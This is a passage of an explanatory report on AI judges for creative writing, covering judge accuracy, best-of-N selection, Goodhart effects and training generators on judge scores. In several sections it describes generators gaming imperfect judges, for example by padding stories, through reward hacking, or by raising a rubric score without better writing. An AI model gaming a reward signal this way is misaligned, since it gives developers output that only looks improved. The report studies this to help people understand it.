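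Training made the models' stories more predictable. OLMo-2's became 7% to 9% less surprising by this measure, and Zephyr's 24% to 25%. But when the researchers asked the models which of two stories was better, they estimated that no trained copy's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they couldn't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Still, the change in the models' writing was much clearer than any change in this preference. This suggests that a model's writing and its judging can change separately, which is a reason to doubt the direct claim.

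As a simple check, the researchers also showed each copy a story next to the same words in random order. When they asked which was better, every copy chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When they asked which was "more creative", the untrained copies still did well, but every trained copy failed. Most tended to choose whichever text came first. One copy of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it had learned that "creative" means "unusual". These were small models, and larger ones may not make this mistake, but the wording of a question can clearly determine whether a judge's answer is useful.

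### Damaging famous passages

Unlike a studio with its films, a researcher can easily change one feature of a text, leave the rest alone, and see how a judge's score responds. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took five passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and damaged each in six ways. Morrison's *Beloved* opens "124 was spiteful." With simpler vocabulary this became "124 was mean", and with every kind of damage at once it became "The house was bad." DeepSeek R1 scored all the versions in five separate runs. Another reasoning model, Qwen QwQ, scored them once. The table shows the average number of points lost on a scale from 1 to 10:

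| Damage | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| No imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Broken-up sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

These judges respond to style, in ways that depend on the author. DeepSeek R1 scored Woolf's passage 5.7 points lower in a generic voice, but Orwell's only 0.4 points lower. The judge's explanations were less reliable than its scores. It often praised a writer's precise choice of words, yet replacing those words hardly changed the score. An author who followed the explanations might spend a long time on revisions that made little difference.

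The ranking of the features is less certain. Swapping a few words changes less of a passage than breaking up all its sentences, so vocabulary may have mattered less only because Moëll changed less of it. DeepSeek R1 may also have recognized the passages, since in another part of the study it named the author or the work for four of five famous literary openings. No people rated the damaged versions, so the study doesn't show whether the changes that lowered the judge's score also spoil the passage for readers.

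### How disagreement limits accuracy

Even a perfect judge can't match every reader when readers disagree, as general readers did about AI prose. In a human test by Motwani and colleagues, pairs of annotators picked the same story 77% to 85% of the time. If agreement is roughly 80%, the highest accuracy a judge could reach against a single annotator depends on where the disagreements fall.

Suppose first that they are spread evenly, so that each annotator picks the more popular story of any pair with the same probability q. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both reject it:

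q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80

This gives q ≈ 0.89, so a judge that always picked the more popular story would match a given annotator 89% of the time. Suppose instead that everyone agrees about 60% of the pairs and opinion is evenly split on the other 40%. Two annotators again agree 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), but the best possible judge matches an annotator only 80% of the time. So when two annotators agree 80% of the time, the limit for a judge can be anywhere from 80% to 89%.

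Pooling annotators' opinions raises the limit on a judge's accuracy. If each annotator has an 89% chance of picking the more popular story, the majority of three picks it about 96% of the time, so a perfect judge could match the majority 96% of the time. Pooling also explains how a judge can predict the average of raters who hardly agree with each other. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 AI-written responses. Their agreement on craft was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but automated scores correlated at 0.62 with their average.

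LitBench's verdicts also pool many opinions, but they have a different kind of noise. In the closest pairs it allows, one story has 14 votes and the other has 10. If two equally good stories each drew 12 votes on average, their totals would differ by at least four nearly half the time by chance alone. Some of the apparent errors of a judge that is 78% accurate are therefore probably cases where the worse story got more votes by chance.

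### Accuracy on stories made for the judge

A high benchmark score shows that a judge agrees with people about works like those in the benchmark. Developers who use the judge to select works or train a model will apply it to different works, because selection and training change what the works are like. Accuracy counts every test pair equally, so a mistake that affects few existing stories barely lowers it. The same mistake matters much more in a search for the highest score, because the search can favor stories that the judge overrates.

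Suppose a judge is right about 80% of ordinary pairs but scores any story that ends by thanking the reader above every story that doesn't. If 1 story in 100 ends this way, only about 2 pairs in 100 contain exactly one such story. Even if the judge got all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy would be about 78%, so the flaw would barely change its benchmark score. But suppose a generator writes 100 drafts, each with the same 1% chance of such an ending, and keeps the one with the highest score. There is a 63% chance that at least one draft thanks the reader, in which case the generator keeps a draft with that ending. Training the generator on the score would make the ending even more common.

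Real AI judges have flaws of this kind. The LitBench judge that strongly preferred longer stories still matched human verdicts on about 70% of the pairs, but a generator could raise its score by padding its stories. A test made only of real stories would not reveal Zephyr's preference for scrambled text.

To find out whether a judge stays accurate, people have to read the works it scored highest. Fein and colleagues partly did this in a small test, in which readers chose the judge's top story over its bottom one only 56.4% of the time, according to the 2026 version of the paper. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 78% on Reddit stories, because it counts individual choices rather than pooled votes. If 56% of readers had preferred the top story in every pair, the judge would have predicted the majority's choice every time.

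## Choosing the best of many drafts

The simplest way to use a judge to produce finished work is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N drafts and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. The result can never be better than the best of those drafts, so even a perfect judge choosing from 100 dull stories can only pick the least dull one.

Coverage, the chance that at least one draft is good enough, limits how well choosing among drafts can work. If 5% of a generator's drafts are good, a set of 10 will include a good one 40% of the time, and a set of 100 will include one 99% of the time.

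### How much selection gains

It is possible to work out the gain from selection if the judge's scores are related to true quality in a simple way. Measure both in standard deviations above or below the average draft for the prompt. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the relation between them, and that their correlation is r. Then for each draft

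quality = r × score + remainder

The remainder is everything about the draft's quality that the score misses. It averages zero and is unrelated to the score, so picking the highest score does nothing to it on average. Therefore

expected gain in quality = r × (expected highest score among N drafts)

The second factor is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts it at 3.24 for 1,000. The table below shows the gains for a fairly good judge and a weak one, in standard deviations of quality:

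| Drafts | Average highest score | Gain if r = 0.7 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

Improving the judge helps more here than adding drafts. The weak judge gains less from 1,000 drafts than the better judge gains from 10, and slightly less than a perfect judge would gain from four. Adding drafts also has quickly diminishing returns. Going from 100 drafts to a million doesn't quite double the average highest score.

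The number of points in a standard deviation depends on the generator. Suppose readers would give its drafts 5 out of 10 on average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the better judge's pick from 100 drafts will average about 7.6. If the drafts are so alike that it is only half a point, the pick will average 5.9.

Benchmarks usually report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation, but under the same assumptions one gives the other. For any two drafts, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation r, and the chance that both have the same sign is

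accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%, and 0.3 to about 60%. In the other direction, the 78% of the best LitBench judge corresponds to a correlation of 0.77. The 53.9% that LLM judges averaged on WritingPreferenceBench corresponds to only 0.12, at which picking from 100 drafts gains 0.3 standard deviations.

These conversions probably overstate the correlations, since both benchmarks left out pairs of nearly equal quality. With a correlation of 0.77, the LitBench judge's top choice among 64 AI stories should have been about 3.6 standard deviations better than its bottom choice, but readers preferred the top choice only about 57% of the time. Either the judge was much less accurate on AI stories than on Reddit stories, or the 64 stories were so similar that readers had trouble noticing even a gap of that size.

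### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N leaves the generator alone, but it changes which drafts people see. KL divergence, the measure of how far outputs have moved from those of the original generator, works here too. Let u be the share of the generator's possible drafts that score lower than a given draft. That draft wins if the other N − 1 drafts all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N drafts could be the one in question. Selection therefore makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely to appear as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning drafts gives

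KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

For 100 drafts this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6. For 10 drafts it is 1.4.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make it produce the better one every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The formula keeps growing with N and gives 3.6 for 100 drafts. The formula is nearly exact when the generator almost never writes the same thing twice, as with short stories.

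Beirami and colleagues also show that the judge scores the selected draft higher than a fresh draft at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 99% for 100 drafts. If the joint normal model holds, the draft selected from 100 is actually better than a fresh one about 92% of the time when r is 0.7, and about 71% when r is 0.3.

### When the top score misleads

Even when the formula holds, the winning draft's score overstates its quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a model in which the score equals true quality plus unrelated noise. Choosing the highest score then favors both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If r is the correlation between score and quality, the real share of the winner's apparent lead is r squared, or 49% when r is 0.7 and 9% when r is 0.3. A developer who judges a system by its winning scores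 will greatly overestimate its improvement.

The top-scoring draft is often not the best one. In the table, the best of 100 drafts is 2.51 standard deviations above average, but the better judge's pick averages 1.76. The essay *Why the tails come apart* explains this pattern using basketball. Height helps, but the tallest people aren't the best players, because very few people are that tall and most of them have ordinary strength and coordination. Many more people are merely tall, and a few of them are also exceptionally strong and quick.

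The same would happen with a judge that scores only prose style when readers also care about plot. The few drafts with the finest prose will mostly have average plots, and the best story will probably come from the larger group whose prose is merely good. The top-scoring draft is still the best bet, as explained in the essay, because nobody knows which of the others is better.

The top scorer stops being a good bet if the judge has a rare but enormous flaw, like the imaginary judge that overrated any story thanking the reader. Suppose that the judge with a correlation of 0.7 has such a flaw, that it affects one draft in 1,000, and that an affected draft always wins, however good or bad it is:

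| Drafts | Chance that the flaw decides | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

With 10,000 drafts, the system returns something no better on average than its first attempt.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the score is again the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and the system accepts only drafts that score above a steadily rising threshold. If the errors have a heavy tail, like film revenues, and true quality has a much lighter one, the average quality of the accepted drafts falls back to the average of all drafts. A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, but when huge errors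 are much more common than superb drafts, it more likely comes from an ordinary draft with an error of 10.

People tend to distrust results that are surprisingly good. The blog post *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) gives the example of a company that tests a change to its product on some of its users. An improvement of 2% is persuasive, but an improvement of 50% probably means that someone set up the test wrongly. Best-of-N always returns the draft with the highest score, without checking whether that score is too high to be believable.

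If the errors have a light enough tail and are unrelated to quality, average quality rises without limit as the threshold goes up, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked two open reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 passages by a Llama model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A program that searched for strings of text with extreme scores found only modest scores. The results for random strings were less clear, and a stronger search might have found more extreme scores, but the researchers found no good evidence of a heavy tail.

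That is reassuring only about the worst case. Kwa and colleagues think that real judges' errors probably do depend on quality, and then light tails are not enough to ensure that the judge picks the best drafts. For example, a judge might score the best and worst drafts exactly right but make large, light-tailed errors on the middle two thirds. When there are many drafts, some middling draft will get a mistaken score higher than that of any of the best drafts. The judge will then pick a draft at most one standard deviation above average, and giving it more drafts won't help.

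### Why more drafts can hurt

So there may be a best number of drafts for a given prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied what that number depends on. Their measure of coverage, C, is larger when good drafts are rarer. In the simplest case, where a share p of the generator's drafts is good and any good draft will do, C is 1/p, so if one draft in ten is good, C is 10. They measure the judge's error, ε, as the square root of its average squared error over the generator's ordinary drafts.

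Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they prove that the shortfall, meaning how much worse the selected draft is than a good one, is on average no more than about

C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger set of drafts is more likely to contain a good one. The second grows because selection can make a draft up to N times as likely to appear, which can greatly increase the effect of the judge's errors on drafts that were rare before. The square root appears because ε is an average over all drafts, so for a given ε, the judge can be badly wrong about only a small share of them.

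Suppose C is 10, ε is 0.01 and quality runs from 0 to 1. The bound is then about 1.03 for 10 drafts, 0.20 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. Because the constants are missing, only the shape of the curve is meaningful. It falls and then rises. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the shortfall itself, and not just the bound, grows with the square root of N, so more drafts can do harm. Developers seldom know C or ε for a given prompt, so they can't calculate where to stop.

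Experiments on school mathematics show how much the judge matters. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, made 8,192 attempts at every question, and four reward models of different sizes each picked its top-scoring answer. Accuracy was 13.1% higher than for a single attempt when the largest reward model chose, but 5.6% lower when the smallest did. The smallest still raised accuracy when it had fewer attempts to choose from.

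Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method. It uses all the drafts' scores to set a minimum, rejects every draft below it, and picks at random among the rest, with better odds for higher-scoring drafts. A draft with an absurdly high score isn't chosen automatically, because it is only one of many candidates. Their guarantee for this method doesn't get worse as the number of drafts grows. With the smallest judge, the method turned the loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the largest, it did about as well as best-of-N. The developer still has to decide how cautious to be, and the right setting depends on how bad the judge's errors are.

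### Combining weak judges

A developer with several mediocre judges can also combine them. If one overrates long drafts and another overrates jokes, a draft that both like is a safer choice than either judge's favorite. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this with a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions 100 times, and the researchers had up to 33 open reward models and LLM judges to choose among the answers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the four sets:

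| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Simple averaging gained almost nothing, because it gives bad judges as much weight as good ones. Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate judges. Measuring each judge's accuracy would normally take thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, but Weaver estimates accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree.

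Three judges are enough to show how this works. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that each judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, and that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If two judges have accuracies a and b, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × (how often they agree) − 1

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. If all three judges do better than guessing, only accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% fit these figures. The developer thus learns each judge's accuracy without marking any answers. The best way to combine their votes then gives the 90% judge more than five times the weight of the 60% judge. Weaver applies the same idea to many judges, using a few marked questions to estimate what share of answers is correct.

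The method's weak point is its assumption that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If most of the judges score clichés highly, they will agree about clichéd stories, and the method will count their agreement as accuracy. A judge with better taste will disagree with the majority and get less weight. Almost all the LLM judges did worse than guessing on the English scripts in WritingPreferenceBench, for example, so pooling their votes would probably have made the choice worse. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that even on Weaver's questions, each extra judge helped less, because the judges shared biases on hard questions. Taking the most common answer takes less computation, but it doesn't work for stories because no two drafts are the same.

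### A writing judge trained on professional edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), a separate study from the one on prize-winning authors, reports the most detailed test of selection on creative writing. The researchers trained a small language model as a judge, using 1,000 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by language models and then edited by professional writers. Each paragraph had quality scores from 1 to 10 for the versions before and after editing. The judge learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the scores. Because the two versions say much the same thing, the judge has to learn from differences in the writing.

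They tested it on 4,729 pairs of texts from five sources. Its overall accuracy of 74.3% is the average of five very different results:

| Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human writing against AI writing | 99.8% |
| Long texts by people and AI | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions of them | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors against writing students | 67.3% |
| AI answers that visitors to LM Arena voted on | 51.0% |

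A program can get the first set right just by detecting AI text, as Pangram did with 100%, but detection doesn't help when an AI wrote all the drafts. The 72.6% is a better guide to choosing among those, because its pairs include small improvements to a single AI paragraph. The judge did no better than guessing on the LM Arena votes, so it learned the taste of professional writers, not the general public. It still did much better than general models. OpenAI's o3 averaged 64% over the five sets and GPT-4o only 41%, mostly because GPT-4o preferred AI writing to human writing. Newer models may well do better.

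Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the judge to select revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the professionals' edits, revised each draft 20 times by finding weak phrases such as clichés and rewriting them. The researchers discarded any revision that the judge scored below the first draft. For each prompt, three of nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random choice from the remaining revisions, and the revision with the highest score.

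| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

An average rank of 1.58 out of three means the selected revision ranked above the other two texts in about 71% of comparisons. Most of the improvement came from selection. On average, a random revision ranked 0.17 places better than the first draft, and the selected revision ranked another 0.51 places better. This probably understates the judge's contribution, because the "random" revisions had already passed its first check. The result is good evidence for the selection claim because the people who ranked the texts were professionals who had no part in the scoring.

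The judge's scores agreed with the writers' preferences in 66% of pairs, and in 72.2% when the two scores were more than one point apart. When the gap was half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time. That limits how much generating more revisions could help, because the top few of 1,000 would have nearly the same score, and such small differences barely predict which one a writer would prefer. The texts were short, and on whole stories, a reward model trained on professional edits did no better than chance in the StoryAlign test.

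Chakrabarty and colleagues say their approach removes some of the bad habits of AI prose but leaves it "no where near expert quality writing". To measure the remaining gap, they retrained the judge with additional paragraphs by award-winning authors and published writing students, then had it score new passages. Passages by award-winning authors had a median score of 8.9. Those by language models that received only a short description of what to write had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. With a detailed account of the content, the best model reached about 7, while students working from the same account reached 8.6.

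These scores are weaker evidence than the writers' rankings. The researchers had given every added paragraph by an award-winning author a score of 10, so the judge may have learned to reward any sign of human authorship. Still, the improvement with detailed prompts is consistent with best-of-N's ceiling. All 20 revisions started from the same first draft. The judge could choose the one with the fewest clichés, but if the draft's idea was dull, it was probably dull in all 20.

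## Training a generator on a judge's scores

Training a generator on a judge's scores might lead it to start from better ideas, which selecting among its outputs can't do. But the judge then has to score work by a generator that keeps changing in response to its scores.

### One round of training

Suppose a generator writes four stories for a prompt and the judge scores them 6, 5, 5 and 4. The training procedure subtracts the average, 5, from each score, which leaves +1, 0, 0 and −1. It then adjusts the generator's internal numbers so that each piece of text in the top story becomes slightly more likely in its context and each piece in the bottom story slightly less likely. The two average stories have no effect. If all four stories had scored 5, the generator would not have changed.

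The standard goal of this training, averaged over all the prompts, is to maximize

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original generator

where λ (lambda) is the constant that sets how strongly the developers hold the generator back. For a single prompt, a formula that Motwani and colleagues use in their analysis gives the generator that reaches the maximum. It makes each story's new probability proportional to

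old probability × exp(score / λ)

Suppose a generator is equally likely to write either of two stories before training, and the judge scores them 0.6 and 0.5. After training, it writes the higher-scoring story 88% of the time if λ is 0.05, but only 55% of the time if λ is 0.5.

Best-of-N with N = 100 requires 100 drafts for every story. Training takes a lot of compute up front, but afterward each story takes only one draft. Training can also make rare successes common. If 1 story in 1,000 has a really good twist, and each round of training doubles the odds of such a story, about half the stories will have one after ten rounds. Training can spread the judge's mistakes in the same way. If the judge wrongly favors stories that thank the reader, and their odds also double each round, they would go from 1 story in 100 to more than half after seven rounds.

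Motwani and colleagues prove a direct link between selection and training. Suppose that each draft's score is the chance that the judge prefers it to another draft by the same generator. For a small training step of size β, which is 1/λ in the formula above, the improvement in average quality is then approximately

(β / 2) × generation-verification gap for two drafts

With a gap of 0.04 and a β of 0.5, quality rises by 0.01. So if choosing between two drafts improves quality, a small enough step of training on the same choices does too. The proof covers only one step. Applying it to the next step requires a positive gap for the changed generator, which may write drafts that are too similar to each other or stories that the judge overrates.

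A judge may be inaccurate on a generator's work even before training starts. Razin and colleagues trained a judge on an existing collection of AI answers, and it judged 76% of pairs from that collection correctly. It judged only 59% correctly when the pairs came from the generator it would train. They found that when a judge was accurate on other texts but not on the generator's own, it trained the generator poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

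### Reward variance

Accuracy measures only whether a judge puts works in the right order. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, because a generator learns nothing from four stories with the same score and very little from four with nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, the average squared distance between a draft's score and the generator's average score for that prompt. Drafts that the generator almost never writes hardly affect the variance, however high or low they score.

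Their first theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise average quality by a given amount. This time is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, λ, the length of the outputs, and how strongly the generator's outputs respond to changes in its internal numbers. The theorem holds whether developers measure improvement by the judge's score or by true quality.

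The proof starts with the slope that training follows, which is how much the average score changes when the generator's internal numbers change slightly. If all the likely drafts score about the same, making one more likely at the expense of another barely changes the average, so the slope is nearly flat. Razin and colleagues also show that low variance in the scores limits how fast the slope can change, so it can't quickly become steep.

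A judge could rank every possible story correctly, scoring gibberish near 0 and masterpieces near 1, yet give every story the generator is likely to write a score between 0.500 and 0.501. This judge would be ideal for best-of-N, since the best draft would still have the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that no judge can do better at best-of-N than one with perfect accuracy.

It is almost useless for training. If the likely scores are spread evenly over that narrow range, their variance is a millionth of what it would be over the range from 0 to 1. The cube root of a million is 100, so the theorem's minimum training time is 100 times as long. The actual delay can be longer. Without a KL penalty, a generator that writes only two stories, scored 0.500 and 0.501, takes 1,000 times as long to improve as it would if the scores were 0 and 1. With a KL penalty weight λ of 0.05, it would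 never write the better story more than 50.5% of the time.

Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would solve the problem in this example. In practice, training estimates the slope from a few drafts at a time, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the random error in that estimate. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and found the same trends as before. A widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) rescales automatically by dividing the scores in each batch of drafts by their spread. This helps if small differences in score are meaningful, but it amplifies random differences just as much.

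### A worse judge can train faster

The second theorem compares two extreme judges. One has perfect accuracy but gives scores that are close together, as in the example above. As the scores get closer, training time grows without limit. The other judge gives one good story the top score and ranks all the others in the wrong order. If only 100 stories were possible, this judge would rank at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. Training on its scores still raises true quality quickly, because the generator learns to write the one good story.

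Nobody would want a generator that writes only one story, and the bad judge succeeds only because its favorite happens to be good. Training time is also inversely proportional to that story's original probability, so the judge can't quickly teach the generator to favor a masterpiece that the generator initially writes once in a billion attempts. The proof covers a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, so learning about one story has no effect on similar ones. Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is harmful, but they show that at almost any level of accuracy, some judges train a generator quickly and others slowly, so developers can't choose a judge by accuracy alone.

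The best judge also depends on the generator. Suppose one judge rewards only surprise endings and another rewards only funny dialogue. A generator that sometimes writes surprise endings but never jokes can learn only from the first judge, because the second gives all its drafts the same low score. A generator that sometimes jokes but never writes surprise endings can learn only from the second. A third theorem generalizes this example, so a single public ranking of judges can't be right for every generator.

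### Seven judges compared

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using general requests instead of fiction. Collecting human verdicts would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of each answer. They trained five judges to predict ArmoRM's preferences. The judges differed in how many of their training pairs came from Pythia's own answers.

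They built a sixth judge by taking ArmoRM's scores and multiplying them by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which kept every ranking correct. ArmoRM itself was the seventh. They put all the judges' scores on a common scale before comparing them:

| Judge | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
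| 75% from Pythia | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% from Pythia | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% from Pythia | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| None from Pythia | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Training on the squeezed judge's scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on the scores of less accurate judges. This is less surprising than the theorem, because the squeezed judge gave almost no guidance on half the prompts. More strikingly, early in training, using one of the imperfect judges raised the unaltered ArmoRM's score faster than training on that score directly. With longer training, true quality leveled off sooner under the imperfect judges and could fall. Generators trained with the accurate judges also reached a given level of true quality with less KL divergence, meaning they had changed less.

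After the first of six stretches of training, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality. Accuracy on Pythia's answers correlated at −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of judges, and the negative one is partly because the researchers included a judge built to be accurate and slow. When they repeated the experiment with a smaller version of Pythia, the correlation for variance was only 0.41. It was lower still, at 0.26, when they repeated the experiment with judges whose variances were similar. Reward variance matters when it is very low, but it is a less dependable guide for choosing among ordinary judges.

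Another experiment used four public reward models to train several generators. The reward model that scored lowest on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest reward variance for every generator. Training with it also produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score, but true quality did not rise to match. Among the other three, the best judge varied by generator.

### A model that learns from its own verdicts

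The most informative training experiment on fiction is by Motwani and colleagues. They started with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It was one of the two small Qwen models that had chosen among their own stories better than chance, as judged by GPT-5.2, even with only two drafts to choose from.

The researchers then used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge and trained another copy as the generator. For each prompt, the generator wrote eight stories and the judge compared all 28 possible pairs on one criterion, such as whether the plot was coherent. A story's score was the share of the other seven that it beat.

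This scoring method keeps reward variance high. If the judge ranks the eight stories consistently, their scores are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, even if the stories are very similar. By contrast, Llama 3.3 gave all 100 AI stories in an earlier test full marks for creativity, and a generator trained on those marks would not have changed. But the scores spread out just as widely when the judge is guessing.

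The rubric had 13 criteria. Training began with one, whether the story followed the prompt, and the researchers added another every 100 steps, moving from plot and character to dialogue, style and finally originality. The newest criterion counted for half the score, and the older ones shared the other half. By the end of the 1,300 steps, the judge was making 364 comparisons for every prompt.

Judging one criterion at a time gives the generator clearer feedback. If a single verdict covers 13 equally important criteria, each affects the verdict only a thirteenth as strongly as it would if judged alone. The information a yes-or-no verdict carries about a criterion depends on the square of that strength. Motwani and colleagues calculate that an overall verdict on two closely matched stories therefore carries about 1/169 as much information about their dialogue as a verdict on dialogue alone.

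They chose 100 steps after training several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion. Each model kept improving on its criterion, but the overall quality of its stories improved only until about step 100 and then declined, which is over-optimization on a small scale. For example, a generator that learns only to raise the tension will write better stories at first, but will later add tension at the expense of other qualities.

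Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories by the trained and original models, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and they showed no clear preference for longer stories. This is good evidence that training on a judge's scores can improve a generator, because the annotators had no part in the training and the trained model keeps its improvement without the judge.

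The experiment also counts against the direct claim. The judge was a copy of the original model, so the original already had all the judging ability used in training, yet it wrote worse stories than the trained model. Turning that ability into better writing took 1,300 training steps. Some of the improvement may also be due to the people who wrote the rubric, since they gave the judge 13 criteria to look for.

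### What the rubric and the comparisons each added

For comparison, Motwani and colleagues trained the same model in a more common way, with a judge giving each story a single score based on the whole rubric. The score rose steadily to near its maximum, while the stories' win rate against the original model fluctuated without consistent improvement. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the final version won 57.5% of its comparisons with the original, while the model trained on one criterion after another won 73.9%. Training on the fixed rubric also made the writing more repetitive and occasionally led to strings of stray symbols in the stories.

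Other versions of the experiment show which changes helped most, again according to GPT-5.2:

| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric, single scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, single scores | 55.7% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, comparisons in pairs | 73.9% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 50.5% |

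Comparing stories in pairs accounted for most of the gain. Adding the criteria gradually contributed about four points, and on a separate writing test it gave slightly lower scores than using the whole rubric from the start. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter, because three random orders did at least as well as the planned one. For answers to health questions, however, adding criteria gradually helped a great deal and comparing in pairs helped only a little, probably because a judge can assess whether an answer lists a drug's side effects more reliably than whether a story's plot is clear.

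The last row shows that adding the KL penalty removed almost the entire gain on this test. The main version of the method had no such penalty and relied on the changing criteria to keep the generator from exploiting any one of them.

Two other large models also compared the trained and original stories on a different set of prompts. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 65.4%. But when each judge scored the stories separately on a scale from 0 to 100, the results were less consistent:

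| Judge | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 40.0 |

So Claude preferred the trained model's stories in direct comparisons but gave them slightly lower scores when rating each story individually. Individual scores are poor at detecting small differences, so the lower scores don't cancel the annotators' preference. But the mixed results do suggest that the improvement was modest, since a large one should have been visible to all three judges by either method.

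### Judges trained on human choices

Unlike the judge in that experiment, the one in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) was specially trained in what people like. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs, and the researchers, at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, added further pairs on which several commercial models agreed. They trained the judge to analyze both stories in writing before choosing one. It agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for an ordinary reward model that only gives a score.

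The generator was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Before the judge was involved, the researchers trained it on a large collection of stories and on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. It then learned from the judge's verdicts, and human evaluators compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before training with a judge | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
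| The same model after standard training with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

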